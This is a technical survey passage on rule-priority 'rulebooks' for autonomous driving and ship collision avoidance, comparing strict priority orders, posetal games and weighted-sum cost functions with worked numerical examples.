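Where local rules rank in the combined order affects safety. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS) let local authorities issue special rules that take precedence, and the United States has such provisions for the Great Lakes. Lercher and colleagues propose modeling this by ranking the local guideline above the entire COLREGS guideline. But collision avoidance is a concern in the COLREGS guideline, so a local speed limit would outrank it unless the local guideline had its own collision concern. The preservation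 result doesn't help, because it protects only the upper guideline, which here is the local one. Putting collision avoidance in a separate core above the local rules would solve this.

### Organizing hundreds of rules

Engineers could consider every pair of the 15 or so rules in nuTonomy's 2019 code. Full coverage would take an estimated 200 rules, which form 19,900 pairs, too many to consider individually in practice. Censi and colleagues expect to organize those rules into about a dozen ordered priority groups, and twelve groups form only 66 pairs.

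Chang and colleagues turn this idea into a formal structure, the *hierarchical rulebook*, for their ScenicRules benchmark. Its priorities apply between groups of rules. If one group outranks another, every rule in it outranks every rule in the other. Each group is also a small rulebook with its own internal order, in which the rules might have equal rank, or those about pedestrians and cyclists might come first. The benchmark has 19 rules, for which Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders above 10³⁵. They sort the rules into seven groups, which can form a single line in 7! = 5,040 ways:

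| Group | Purpose of its rules |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Protect road users directly |
| Road compliance | Keep the car where the road layout permits |
| Safety-enhancing | Promote safer and smoother traffic |
| Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| Precautionary | Reduce risks that may arise later |
| Progress | Bring the car closer to its destination |
| Passenger comfort | Keep the ride smooth |

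The first five are in Chang and colleagues' baseline order, highest priority first. Progress and comfort are at the bottom.

When the groups form a single line, a hierarchical rulebook is a stack of layered rulebooks, so a lower group only breaks ties in the groups above it. The internal order of each group is therefore important. Suppose a car 1.8 meters wide has to pass through a gap of 2.8 meters, and two rules of equal rank require 1 meter of clearance on the left and on the right. Moving left improves the right clearance by exactly as much as it worsens the left. All positions, including one that touches the left side, are incomparable rather than tied, so no lower group can choose between them. (A separate collision rule would exclude contact, but not a gap of 1 centimeter.) Adding the two shortfalls doesn't separate the positions, because the total is always 1 meter. Adding their squares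 favors the middle, where the total is 0.5 square meters, compared with 1 at either edge.

Chang and colleagues reorder the groups for different contexts. An ambulance, for example, puts progress above road compliance. They also suggest giving social interpretability more weight in dense traffic, where hesitation confuses other drivers, and ranking precautionary and safety-enhancing rules higher for a car with weak brakes. They can also learn a group order from people's preferences.

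Reordering rules requires deciding when a car should switch from one order to another. A car near the boundary of "dense traffic" might rank x above y at one moment and y above x the next, and the guarantee that preferences never cycle applies only within a single rulebook. A designer can sometimes avoid switching by putting the context into a rule. For example, a rule that measures delay for ambulances on duty, and is zero for every other vehicle, could rank above road compliance, while ordinary progress stays near the bottom. One fixed rulebook would then work for both ambulances and other vehicles, but each exception would need an extra rule.

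### Several drivers, each with a rulebook

In traffic, the outcome of one car's choice also depends on what other drivers choose, and they may have different rulebooks. Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues model this in *Posetal Games* (2022). A *posetal game* consists of a set of players, the actions open to each player, and a partially ordered set (poset) of metrics for each player. Each player ranks the joint outcomes by the same comparison test as in a rulebook.

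A player's action is a *best response* if, given what the others do, no other action would be strictly better for that player. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's action is a best response, though a player might still have an alternative action whose outcome is incomparable with the current one.

Suppose two cars, A and B, meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one of them:

| | B goes | B waits |
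|---|---|---|
| A goes | Collision | B loses 10 seconds |
| A waits | A loses 10 seconds | Both lose 10 seconds |

If both drivers care only about avoiding collisions, every combination except both going is an equilibrium. If each also has a rule against delay, ranked below the collision rule, both waiting is no longer an equilibrium, because either driver could save 10 seconds by going. In the two equilibria that remain, one car waits while the other goes, and the drivers still need a way to choose which one waits.

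The example illustrates a general result in *Posetal Games*. Refining the players' preferences can remove equilibria but never add any, for the same reason that a safe change to a rulebook never adds optimal trajectories.

A refinement can also remove every equilibrium. Suppose the law lets two drivers use either of two lanes. One driver wants them to be in the same lane, and the other wants them to be in different lanes. All four combinations are equilibria under the law alone, but none remains an equilibrium once the drivers add their wishes, because one of them always wants to switch. *Posetal Games* gives two sufficient conditions on the players' preferences for a game with finitely many actions to have an equilibrium without randomized choices.

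Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil study a stricter version in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2024), in which each player has a fully ranked list of objectives. In their highway example, one vehicle is an ambulance whose highest priority is to reach its goal. Both vehicles' lists include avoiding collisions and put saving control effort last. Lercher and colleagues object that requiring a complete ranking of legal duties would heavily burden regulators.

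### From legal guidelines to ship encounters

Lercher and colleagues built a system that generates a posetal game from a legal guideline and applied it to ships. The COLREGS assign duties to pairs of vessels: one must give way by changing course, and the other must "stand on", or hold its course and speed. With three vessels, these duties can conflict. For example, a ship may have to stand on for a vessel overtaking it and turn to starboard for one crossing its path.

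Their guideline ranks collision avoidance above the duties to give way and to stand on, but ranks neither duty above the other. For any encounter, the system works out each ship's duties toward every other ship and gives each duty its own score. Duties of the same kind toward different ships are incomparable.

A concern can be split safely later if its scores are kept separate, but not if a single rule gives all collisions one common score. For example, a regulator who ranks duties toward fishing vessels above duties toward ordinary motor vessels only adds priorities between scores that were already separate. The new categories must cover every duty, since any duty they omit would drop out of the ranking.

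Each ship can refine the legal preferences, for instance by adding its own goals below them. Every equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium of the game based on the law alone. Lercher and colleagues call these outcomes *legal*, meaning that each ship violates the law as little as it can given what the others do, though it may still break some rules.

The ships also have to agree on an equilibrium without revealing their private goals. In a protocol called *belief play*, each ship computes the equilibria of a game in which it has its own full preferences and the other ships have only the legal ones. The ships broadcast their lists and keep the equilibria that appear on all of them. Because each ship has checked its own best response against its full preferences, exactly the true equilibria remain. The ships then choose the one that scores best on a public measure of collisions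 and rule violations.

Lercher and colleagues tested the system in seven simulated encounters of two to four ships, in which each ship committed to a complete trajectory at the start. In an encounter of three motor vessels, the number of equilibria fell with each refinement, as the theory predicts:

| Preferences | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Law only | 102 |
| Every ship adds its own performance goals | 17 |
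| One ship also ranks giving way above standing on | 11 |
| Another ranks standing on above giving way | 6 |

In a version with a fishing vessel, ranking duties by vessel class cut the number of legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In each of the 42 eliminated equilibria, a motor vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

No ships collided in the chosen equilibria, but five of the seven encounters involved rule violations, 13 in all. The audit classified every violation as "forced", meaning that the ship could not do better on that rule without doing worse on one of higher or incomparable priority. Any equilibrium would give this result, because a ship that could improve on a rule at the expense of lower-ranked rules only would not be playing a best response. The audit therefore confirms that the software works as designed and shows which rules the ships violated to avoid doing worse on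 others, but it is not independent evidence that the ships behaved well.

In four further runs, one ship ignored the law and headed straight for its goal at full speed. The system can detect such a ship from public information by checking whether its action is a best response under the law. It detected the ship in three runs. In the fourth, the law required the ship to hold its course anyway, so there was no violation to detect. The paper's abstract reports success in all tested cases without mentioning this exception.

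Belief play took 22 to 271 messages in the four encounters used to compare protocols. In a simpler protocol, the ships pass a plan around and each replaces its own part with a best response until no ship changes its part. This took about 11 to 18 messages on average, but a single run didn't find the best equilibrium in any of the four encounters. With 20 restarts, it found the best equilibrium in three encounters and came close in the fourth.

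The method is far from ready for ordinary road traffic, which Lercher and colleagues leave to future work. The ships chose from fixed lists of trajectories and didn't replan as the encounter developed. The largest encounter already had 164,934 combinations of trajectories, and this number grows exponentially with the number of ships. Belief play also assumes that everyone follows the protocol and puts the law first, but human drivers don't broadcast lists of equilibria.

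### Recording where the priorities come from

An arrow in a rulebook records that clearance outranks lane keeping, but not who decided this, which law it comes from, or what traffic conditions the author had in mind. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) raise this criticism in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. They argue that a rulebook's content and the choice of which rulebook to use in a given situation both rest on assumptions, which developers need to document when they design the car. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving functions, also requires developers to trace their specifications and designs.

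They address this by recording the specification in *ontologies*, formal descriptions of things and their relationships that software can check for contradictions. One ontology describes the road environment, and another links the car's permitted maneuvers to the legal sources behind them.

In one German example, a pedestrian wants to use a marked crossing. The analysis begins with the traffic code and the court cases and commentaries that interpret it. Developers then write down the facts that trigger the duty to stop, including a valid crossing and the pedestrian's intention to use it. A car can't observe that intention directly, so the ontology records it as an assumption behind the decision to stop. If a car later fails to stop for a child who crosses outside the markings, investigators can trace the decision back to the assumption that failed.

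Salem and colleagues don't claim that this guarantees legal compliance. Software can show that a specification is consistent, but experts still have to judge whether it interprets the law correctly and covers the situations that matter. Because the method produces permitted maneuvers, such as stopping, and doesn't rank trajectories by how badly they violate a rule, it could document a rulebook but not replace one.

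Such documentation would be particularly useful when a union of rulebooks produces a loop. Software can list the priorities in the loop, but engineers need to know the source of each one to ask the responsible authority which to drop.

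## How a rulebook differs from a single cost function

Many motion planners have no priorities that could conflict, because they rank trajectories with a *scalar cost function*. It gives each trajectory a single number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest one. The number is usually a weighted sum of penalties,

J(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x),

where the penalties r₁, …, rₙ can be the same violation metrics as in a rulebook and the weights are positive.

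### The overtaking example with weights

Under the overtaking rulebook, trajectory b, which passes the obstacle too closely, is incomparable with trajectory c, which crosses the lane boundary. A scalar cost function can't make two trajectories incomparable, because it gives each one a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is smaller.

Suppose trajectories a, b, c and d are 30, 50, 51 and 53 meters long. Each meter costs 1 point and a blocked path costs 1,000, so a always comes last. The order of the others depends on the weights for clearance and lane keeping:

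| Clearance weight | Lane-keeping weight | Cost of b | Cost of c | Cost of d | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 60 | 63 | 65 | b, c, d, a |
| 12 | 8 | 62 | 59 | 61 | c, d, b, a |
| 10 | 8 | 60 | 59 | 61 | c, b, d, a |
| 10 | 9 | 60 | 60 | 62 | b and c tie, then d, a |

All four rows preserve the rulebook's preferences. The top two match its two priority refinements, but no ranking of these rules can produce the order c, b, d, a.

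The weights determine which trajectory the car chooses, even though nobody has stated a priority between clearance and lane keeping. Trajectory b has a lower cost than c whenever the clearance weight exceeds the lane-keeping weight by less than 1, which is the cost of the extra meter in c's path. An engineer can therefore change the result by accident. Suppose the weights are 10 and 8, so the car chooses c, and someone triples the weight on path length to stop the car from taking detours. Now b has a cost of 160 and c has a cost of 161, so the car chooses b and passes too close. In the rulebook, path length could never have this effect because it ranks below both clearance and lane keeping.

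The car has to choose b or c in the end, so a manufacturer can reasonably make that choice in advance with a cost function. A single cost function doesn't suit a regulator who wants to leave the choice to others. The regulator could instead publish a range of permitted weights and recognize only the preferences that hold for all of them. If the range includes all positive weights, the result is the Pareto order, which is a partial order and not a single cost.

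### Many small violations against a grave one

Suppose a cost function adds 1 point for each joule of energy that the car transfers to people and 100 points for each second the car is outside its lane. Hitting a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 4 meters per second transfers 560 joules, so it scores 560 points. Avoiding the pedestrian by leaving the lane for six seconds scores 600 points. The cost function therefore ranks hitting the pedestrian as better.

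Raising the weight to 10 points per joule fixes this case, since the collision now adds 5,600 points. But a minute outside the lane adds 6,000, so the collision still has the lower total if the detour is that long. A collision at 1 meter per second transfers 35 joules and adds only 350 points, so even four seconds outside the lane scores worse. With a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above lane keeping, the car avoids the pedestrian in all these cases.

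The real-time planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues built sorts violations into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with penalties that differ by orders of magnitude. Even collision avoidance is only a heavily weighted penalty. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one, so they describe this as a bias toward the priorities rather than strict priority.

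### Units and recalibration

If a weighted sum adds 10 points for each joule of harm to people and 100 for each second outside the lane, one second outside the lane counts as much as 10 joules of harm. A weighted sum sets an exchange rate like this between every two rules, whether or not anyone has considered it. If a programmer starts recording time in milliseconds and forgets to adjust the weight, lane violations count a thousand times as much. The same change has no effect on a rulebook that keeps the rules separate.

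Adding a rule to a single cost function can also mean changing the existing weights. If the planner plans only three seconds ahead, time outside the lane adds a penalty of at most 300 points, and at 10 points per joule, any collision above 30 joules adds more than that. Suppose an engineer then adds a rule against blocking junctions, with a penalty of up to 300 points. The two lower rules can now add 600 points together, so the planner may choose a collision of up to 60 joules to avoid breaking them. The engineer has to double the collision weight to restore the old protection, and then check any weights above it. In a rulebook, a new rule ranked below collisions needs no such check, though one near the top can still reverse preferences.

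Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such cost functions (which they write as rewards) as hard to interpret and unintuitive to tune. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to tune the weights. The model receives the current weights, a description of the scenario and sometimes a request from the user. It returns a whole number from 0 to 10 for every weight and explains the changes without technical terms. This makes retuning easier, but the trade-offs between rules can then change from one scenario to the next.

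### When a cost function can imitate a total order

A large enough weight can reproduce strict priority under two conditions: the higher rule has a smallest step, and the lower rule has a bound. Suppose r₁ ranks above r₂. Any two trajectories that differ on r₁ differ by at least δ, and r₂ is always between 0 and B. The cost function is

J(x) = W·r₁(x) + r₂(x).

If x does better than y on r₁, then

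J(y) − J(x) = W·(r₁(y) − r₁(x)) + r₂(y) − r₂(x) ≥ W·δ − B.

This is positive whenever

W > B/δ,

so x has the lower cost, as strict priority requires. If x and y tie on r₁, the first term cancels and r₂ decides. For example, if a planner records time outside the lane in steps of 0.1 seconds and discomfort runs from 0 to 5, any weight above 50 works. At exactly 50, a trajectory that saves 0.1 seconds with the worst possible discomfort ties with one that is perfectly comfortable.

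Operations researchers use the same method. In scheduling visits by electricity technicians, *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses a weight that always puts time spent on jobs ahead of vehicle costs, with 1 added to keep the priority strict.

With more rules, each weight times its rule's smallest step has to exceed the largest total the lower rules can contribute. Suppose every rule has whole-number scores from 0 to 99. The lowest rule can have weight 1. The next needs a weight above 99, so 100 works. The one above that needs more than 99 × 100 + 99 = 9,999, so 10,000 works. Each level multiplies the weight by 100, and the total cost is the scores written side by side, with two digits for each rule.

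Censi and colleagues expect to need about a dozen priority groups. If each is a single level with scores like these, the highest weight is

100¹¹ = 10²²

times the lowest. Computers normally store such numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10²², the numbers that this format can store are 2,097,152 apart. The three lowest levels contribute at most 999,999 points, which is less than half that gap. If two trajectories both have a score of 1 on the top rule and differ only on the three lowest, both costs therefore round to 10²² and the trajectories tie. Seven levels would fit exactly, but eight would be slightly too many.

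Rounding does no harm while the car complies with the high rules, because the total stays small. The scores for lower levels are lost to rounding only when the car has to violate a high rule, which is the situation rulebooks are designed for. A program can avoid the problem by storing the scores as a list and comparing them one by one, but that is a lexicographic comparison and no longer a single cost.

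### Matching only the best trajectory

A planner doesn't need the whole ranking if it can find the best trajectory, and this may take much smaller weights. For linear programs, which have linear objectives and constraints, a weighted sum has the same best solutions as a strict priority order if the ratio between successive weights is large enough. But *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that the weights in earlier results of this kind depend on the problem's constraints, and a car's constraints change whenever the traffic moves. The ratios can also be very large. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) constructs matching problems between two groups of n items in which one Pareto-optimal solution is best only if the first weight is at least (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ times the last, or about 285 billion times for n = 12.

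Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, work out exactly which weights make a weighted sum match strict priority in convex problems. In these problems, mixing two permitted trajectories in any proportion gives another permitted one, with violations no worse than the same mix of theirs. In one of their examples, the planner chooses two numbers from 0 to 10 and gains 2 points per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second. The higher rule limits their sum to 8, and the lower rule limits the first number to 3. Strict priority gives 3 and 5. A weighted sum with linear penalties gives the same answer when both rules have a weight of 2. The higher rule needs no extra weight because the planner can satisfy both rules, so the penalties only have to exceed what it would gain by breaking the rules.

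The shape of the penalty also matters. Suppose each meter of missing clearance saves 4 points elsewhere. With a linear penalty of w points per meter, the planner stops falling short once w exceeds 4. With a squared penalty, it chooses the shortfall s that minimizes

w·s² − 4s,

which is s = 2/w. A weight of 20 leaves a shortfall of 10 centimeters and a weight of 200 leaves 1 centimeter, but no finite weight removes it completely. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Their earlier planner used squared penalties anyway, because these made the optimization more reliable over 28,131 solves.

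They also calibrated weights for three priority levels on recorded driving situations, using linear penalties. Engineers often separate such weights by ratios like 100:10:1. Calibration succeeded for eleven types of scenario. In nine of them, the calibrated weights were equal or close to 2:1:1. In the other two, the top weight was 168 times the others in one and 1,503 times in the other.

In an episode sampled every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 such weights were still valid at the next sample. A weight that fails this test may still produce similar driving. In the median scenario of a separate comparison, a planner with fixed 100:10:1 weights and a strict-priority planner agreed at 99 percent of time steps on whether the car was complying with the vehicle-overlap rules. But violations are rare, so two planners can agree at most steps and still differ at the few where one of them breaks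 a rule.

### Continuous scores have no exact cost function

If scores can take any value in a continuous range, no cost function that gives each trajectory a real number can reproduce the lexicographic order exactly, even if it is far more complicated than a weighted sum. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues credit this result to the economist Gérard Debreu in *Lexicographic Descent*.

Suppose time outside the lane ranks above discomfort, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. A trajectory (s, t) has a lane score of s and a discomfort score of t. Suppose also that a function f gives better trajectories lower numbers.

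1. For each lane score s, the trajectory (s, 0) is better than (s, 1), so f(s, 0) < f(s, 1). There is a gap between these two numbers.
2. If s is less than s′, then (s, 1) is better than (s′, 0), so f(s, 1) < f(s′, 0). The gap for s therefore ends before the gap for s′ begins, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction of whole numbers, such as 3/7. Because the gaps don't overlap, each lane score gets a different fraction.
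4. It is possible to list all such fractions one after another, but it is not possible to list all the real numbers from 0 to 1 in this way. There aren't enough fractions for all the lane scores, so f can't exist.

The argument doesn't apply to a finite list of trajectories, since a planner can number them from best to worst. A weighted sum can also rank any finite list correctly, because each rule has a smallest nonzero difference between trajectories, and large enough weights make that difference outweigh any differences on lower rules. But the weights that work for one list may fail for the next. However large the higher rule's weight W is, two trajectories can differ on that rule by less than 1/W and on the lower rule by 1 in the opposite direction, and the weighted sum then ranks them in the wrong order.

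In practice, this result is a weak argument against cost functions. No sensor can detect every difference in lane position, and few people would want a car to act on a difference of a billionth of a meter. But the result does mean that a designer who wants a cost function to imitate a rulebook exactly has to choose the smallest difference that counts. Some planning algorithms only approximate the rulebook and change the weights as they run.

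### Weighted sums inside the formalism

A scalar cost function is a rulebook with one rule, so a designer can still use a weighted sum within the formalism.

Giving rules equal rank produces only the Pareto order, as Censi and colleagues state for two rules. To get a weighted sum, the designer must also aggregate the rules and choose the weights. Two papers describe this relationship loosely. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* states that weighted approaches "correspond to rules of equal importance", and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* also equates them with ranking all rules equally.

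A designer can also use weighted sums within each priority level and strict priority between levels. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) gives each rule both a weight and a priority number. An agent trades off violations of rules with the same priority number, but no amount of compliance with lower-priority rules justifies violating a higher-priority one. In its example, a robot must not leave a shop with goods it hasn't bought, and must leave with everything in the shop. The ban on taking unpaid goods has the higher priority, so the two rules' weights don't matter. The paper calls rules with different priorities "incomparable", whereas in a rulebook the word means that nobody has ranked the rules against each other.

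### The case for a single cost

Cost functions suit the optimization methods that planners commonly use. Many of these methods improve a trajectory in steps, each time calculating which small change lowers the cost fastest. They can do this when the cost is a smooth weighted sum, and every rule contributes to the result. A strict priority order compares two trajectories by the most important rule on which they differ, so there is no single smooth quantity to reduce.

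Strict priority is also slower to compute. One standard method solves a separate problem for each level and then one for performance, so three levels require solving four problems. In simulations by Hajieghrary and colleagues, a weighted sum with calibrated weights took a median of 1.14 seconds per planning step, and the strict method took 10.85 seconds. Both were research prototypes and far too slow for a car that replans ten times per second, so only the ratio between the two times is informative.

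Solving each step exactly doesn't guarantee better driving over a whole trip. In a comparison of complete episodes by priority level, the weighted planner did better than the strict one in 8 of 11 scenarios and worse in 3. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that strict priority at every step produces better episodes.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to use a single cost, because it usually trains a system to maximize the expected total of the rewards it receives at each step. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* notes that reinforcement learning and optimal control commonly use costs that add up over time because such costs keep the computation manageable. A rule that counts the seconds spent over the speed limit adds up this way, but a rule that measures the worst moment of a trajectory doesn't.

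Finally, a weighted sum allows graded trade-offs. Most drivers would accept a little less clearance for a much smoother ride, and a weight can set how much less. In another comparison by Hajieghrary and colleagues, over 16 simulated scenarios, switching from a planner that didn't separate priority levels to one with strict priority increased comfort violations by a median of 596 percent. The switch also eliminated overlaps between the car's outline and another vehicle's in six of the seven scenarios that had them, but introduced a small overlap in another scenario. Avoiding those overlaps is probably worth a lot of discomfort, but strict priority would impose the same discomfort for a much smaller benefit.

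However, weighted sums can't produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose lane crossing and clearance shortfall are the only rules, and three trajectories score (0, 0.8), (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The third is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. To beat the first, it needs a clearance weight more than 1.67 times the lane weight, and to beat the second, it needs one less than 0.8 times the lane weight. Adding the squares of the scores selects it, with a total of 0.50 against 0.64 and 0.81. A designer who wants graded trade-offs therefore has to choose the shape of the cost function as well as its weights.

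### When a tiny gain beats a large loss

The main objection to strict priority is that a negligible gain on a high rule outweighs any loss below it. Suppose a rulebook ranks time over a solid line above comfort, and the car has two ways around an obstacle:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Time over the line (s) | 3.20 | 3.19 |
| Peak braking (m/s²) | 2 | 8 |

The rulebook ranks y higher, which throws the passengers forward to save a hundredth of a second. Hardly anyone would drive this way, and the saving may be smaller than the error in the car's predictions.

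Lower-priority rules can also go unused. When every available trajectory violates a finely measured high-priority rule, exact ties are rare, so that rule decides almost every comparison. A rulebook with 200 rules might then use only a few of them in the hardest situations. A rule whose violation score never reaches zero, such as path length, has this effect all the time. If a designer ranks path length above comfort, comfort matters only between trajectories of exactly the same length.

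The objection is weaker in ordinary driving, where many trajectories fully comply with the high-priority rules and so tie with violation scores of zero. It is strongest when the car can't comply with those rules, and designers have several ways to respond.

A designer can set a rule's metric to zero over a range of acceptable values, as Censi and colleagues do for clearance. If the line rule counts only time beyond four seconds, x and y both score zero, and x ranks higher because it is more comfortable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* gives the same reason for its risk thresholds.

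The drawback is that the car treats all times within the threshold as equal, so it would spend 3.9 seconds over the line instead of none for a slightly smoother ride. Beyond the threshold, the original problem returns, and 4.19 seconds still beats 4.20 no matter how hard the car has to brake. A threshold therefore works well only if the car can usually stay within it.

If the rule measures time in coarser steps, rounding down to whole seconds, x and y both score 3 and x again wins on comfort. Rounding also provides the smallest step that a weighted sum needs to imitate strict priority. But it treats 3.0 and 3.9 seconds as equal and 3.99 and 4.00 as different, so a tiny gain can still determine the choice at a boundary.

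Veer and colleagues use the coarsest possible steps, recording only whether a trajectory satisfies each rule. With N rules in order of priority, satisfying rule i adds a reward of aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹, where a is greater than 2. For three rules and a = 2.01, the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, so the top reward exceeds the other two combined by 2.07. A small extra term, based on the average margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates the rules, separates trajectories that satisfy the same ones. This term can change the difference between two trajectories by at most 2.01, less than the 2.07 gap, so it never overturns a priority. Even with twelve rules, the highest reward is only about 2,200 times the lowest, compared with 10²² times when each rule is scored from 0 to 99.

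The priorities no longer reflect how bad a violation is. Collisions at 2 and 20 meters per second both count as violations of the collision rule. Only the average margin distinguishes them, and the collision rule counts no more in that average than any other rule. The faster collision could therefore rank higher because it does better on lane position or speed. Censi and colleagues wanted violation metrics to provide guidance for when the car has to break a rule, and much of that guidance is lost.

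Designers who want coarser comparisons are better off rounding the scores than ignoring small differences, because ignoring them can make preferences cycle. Researchers often do ignore them when evaluating planners. Penlington and colleagues treat scores within 0.001 of each other as equal, and Hajieghrary and colleagues set a tolerance for each priority level. This is harmless when comparing two planners, but it can produce a cycle when ranking three or more.

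A designer can also aggregate the two rules by putting them on the same level and adding their scores. With 1 point per second over the line and 0.5 per m/s² of braking, x scores 4.20 and y scores 7.19, so the car chooses x. Of these responses, only this one compares the size of the gain with the size of the loss.

Aggregation also brings back the problems of weighted sums. The designer needs an exchange rate between seconds and braking, and has to reconsider it whenever another rule is added to the level. At this rate, the car would spend almost three more seconds over the line to avoid the harder braking. Aggregation also isn't always permitted. If the law ranks the line rule above comfort, putting them on the same level removes a strict priority, so the new rulebook is no longer a safe refinement of the law. Tiny gains on the combined level also still outweigh large losses on the levels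 below.

Each of these responses adds numbers to a rulebook that was meant to contain only priorities. These numbers are still easier to discuss than the weights of a full cost function. A regulator can ask the public whether four seconds over a solid line is acceptable. It is harder to ask whether each second over the line should carry a penalty of 100 points, because the answer depends on all the other penalties.

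## Computing a trajectory that follows a rulebook

A planner usually has to find a good trajectory among infinitely many, several times per second, rather than rank a short list. The methods below all start from a total order of single rules or groups of rules, and differ in how closely they follow it.

### Why planners complete the rulebook first

A partly ordered rulebook can force a planner to keep a very large number of candidates. Suppose clearance and lane keeping are incomparable, and a route has ten stages. At the first stage the car must spend 0.1 seconds either over the line or too close to parked cars, and at each later stage the time doubles. Each of the 1,024 paths splits the same 102.3 seconds of violation differently between the two rules. No path is better than any other, so the planner can't discard any of them. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the planner needs to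 keep only the best path at each stage.

Any trajectory that is optimal under the completed rulebook is also optimal under the original. Completion keeps every strict preference, so a trajectory that was strictly better under the original would also be strictly better under the completed rulebook, which contradicts optimality there. This result of Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli lets planners use whichever completion is convenient. The converse fails because completion can rule out compromises that were optimal under the original. The proof also requires an exact optimum. A trajectory that is only close to optimal under the completed rulebook may be strictly worse than another one under both rulebooks.

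### Searching a graph

One way to find an exact optimum is to limit the car to a finite set of movements. Each node of a graph is a state of the car, such as a position and speed, and each edge is a short movement from one state to another. Each edge has a list of violation scores, one for each rule, with the most important rule first. The planner searches for the path to the goal whose summed list is lexicographically smallest.

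Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, does this once it compares lists instead of lengths:

1. Label the start with a list of zeros.
2. Among the nodes that have a label but are not yet final, make the one with the smallest label final.
3. For each edge leaving that node, add the edge's violations to the node's label. If the result is smaller than the label at the other end, or that end has no label, put it there.
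4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the goal is final.

Suppose a car starts at S and has to reach G, beyond a parked vehicle. It can drive straight there or go through M, a point in the neighboring lane.

| Edge | Too close (s) | Over the line (s) | Length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to G | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| S to M | 0 | 3 | 26 |
| M to G | 0 | 2 | 26 |

When clearance ranks first, lane keeping second and length last, the search labels G with (2, 0, 50) and M with (0, 3, 26). M has the smaller label, so it becomes final first. The path through M then reaches G with a total of (0, 5, 52), which is smaller than (2, 0, 50) and replaces it, so the car goes around. If lane keeping ranks first and clearance second, the labels are (0, 2, 50) for G and (3, 0, 26) for M. G becomes final first, and the car stays in its lane.

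The search is correct for two reasons. Violations are never negative, so extending a path never makes its label smaller. Adding the same list to two labels also doesn't change their order, because the first position where they differ stays the same. The planner can therefore discard the worse of two paths to M, since no continuation from M can make it the better one.

This second property fails if a rule measures the worst moment of a trajectory. Suppose the top rule measures peak speed above the limit and the next measures discomfort. One path to M has a peak of 2 m/s and a discomfort score of 5, and another has a peak of 4 m/s and a discomfort score of 1. The search keeps the first. But if every path from M to G has a peak of 6 m/s, both complete paths have that peak, and the discarded one is more comfortable. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*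 rejects graph search for this reason, since standard robustness scores depend on the worst moment. The weighted durations in minimum-violation planning avoid this problem because they are summed along the path.

A designer can fix the search by storing the peak value so far in each node. With ten possible peak values, this can make the graph ten times larger, and every other rule of this kind can multiply its size by ten again.

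Graph search enforces strict priority exactly, and adding a rule only makes the lists longer. But the result is optimal only among paths in the graph. If the graph has no path that passes the parked vehicle with 90 centimeters to spare, the search can't find one.

### Relaxing rules from the lowest priority upward

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* instead describes a planner for continuous motion. The planner needs a model of the vehicle, a reference path (the middle of the car's lane) and the positions of other road users. Rules of equal rank form a class, and the classes form a total order.

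The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If that fails, it allows violations of the lowest class, and then of larger or more important sets of classes. With classes A, B and C, from lowest to highest, it tries them in this order:

nothing, A, B, A and B, C, A and C, B and C, all three.

It stops at the first set that works, so it gives up both lower classes before it touches C.

In each attempt, *control barrier functions* enforce the rules that still apply. If h is the margin by which the car satisfies a rule, such as its spare distance from a pedestrian, the simplest version requires

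dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

With α = 0.5 per second, a 10-meter margin may shrink by at most 5 meters per second, and a 2-meter margin by at most 1 meter per second. The margin can approach zero but never cross it. The planner needs a more elaborate version of this constraint because it controls jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and steering acceleration, which affect distance only indirectly.

At every time step, the planner solves a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The objective penalizes control effort and departure from the reference path. When the planner relaxes a rule, it adds slack to that rule's constraint and includes the square of the slack in the objective. Solving one program usually takes less than 0.01 seconds in Matlab.

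Distances between rectangles change abruptly when the nearest corner changes, which doesn't suit this method. The planner therefore covers each vehicle with a row of disks. For a vehicle of length L and width W covered by z disks, each disk has a radius of

√((W/2)² + (L/2z)²).

Three disks need a radius of 1.17 meters to cover a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide, so they stick out 27 centimeters on each side. Six disks stick out only 7.5 centimeters but add more constraints. If the disks fit loosely, the planner may treat a gap as too narrow when the car could legally pass through it.

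The researchers tested the planner on three scenarios with eight rules, covering pedestrians, the drivable area, lane keeping, maximum and minimum speed, comfort, and parked and moving vehicles. In each scenario, the planner could not satisfy all eight rules, but it could satisfy the other seven by relaxing only the lowest-priority rule, minimum speed. The minimum-speed violation was 0.539 in the first scenario and 0.646 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

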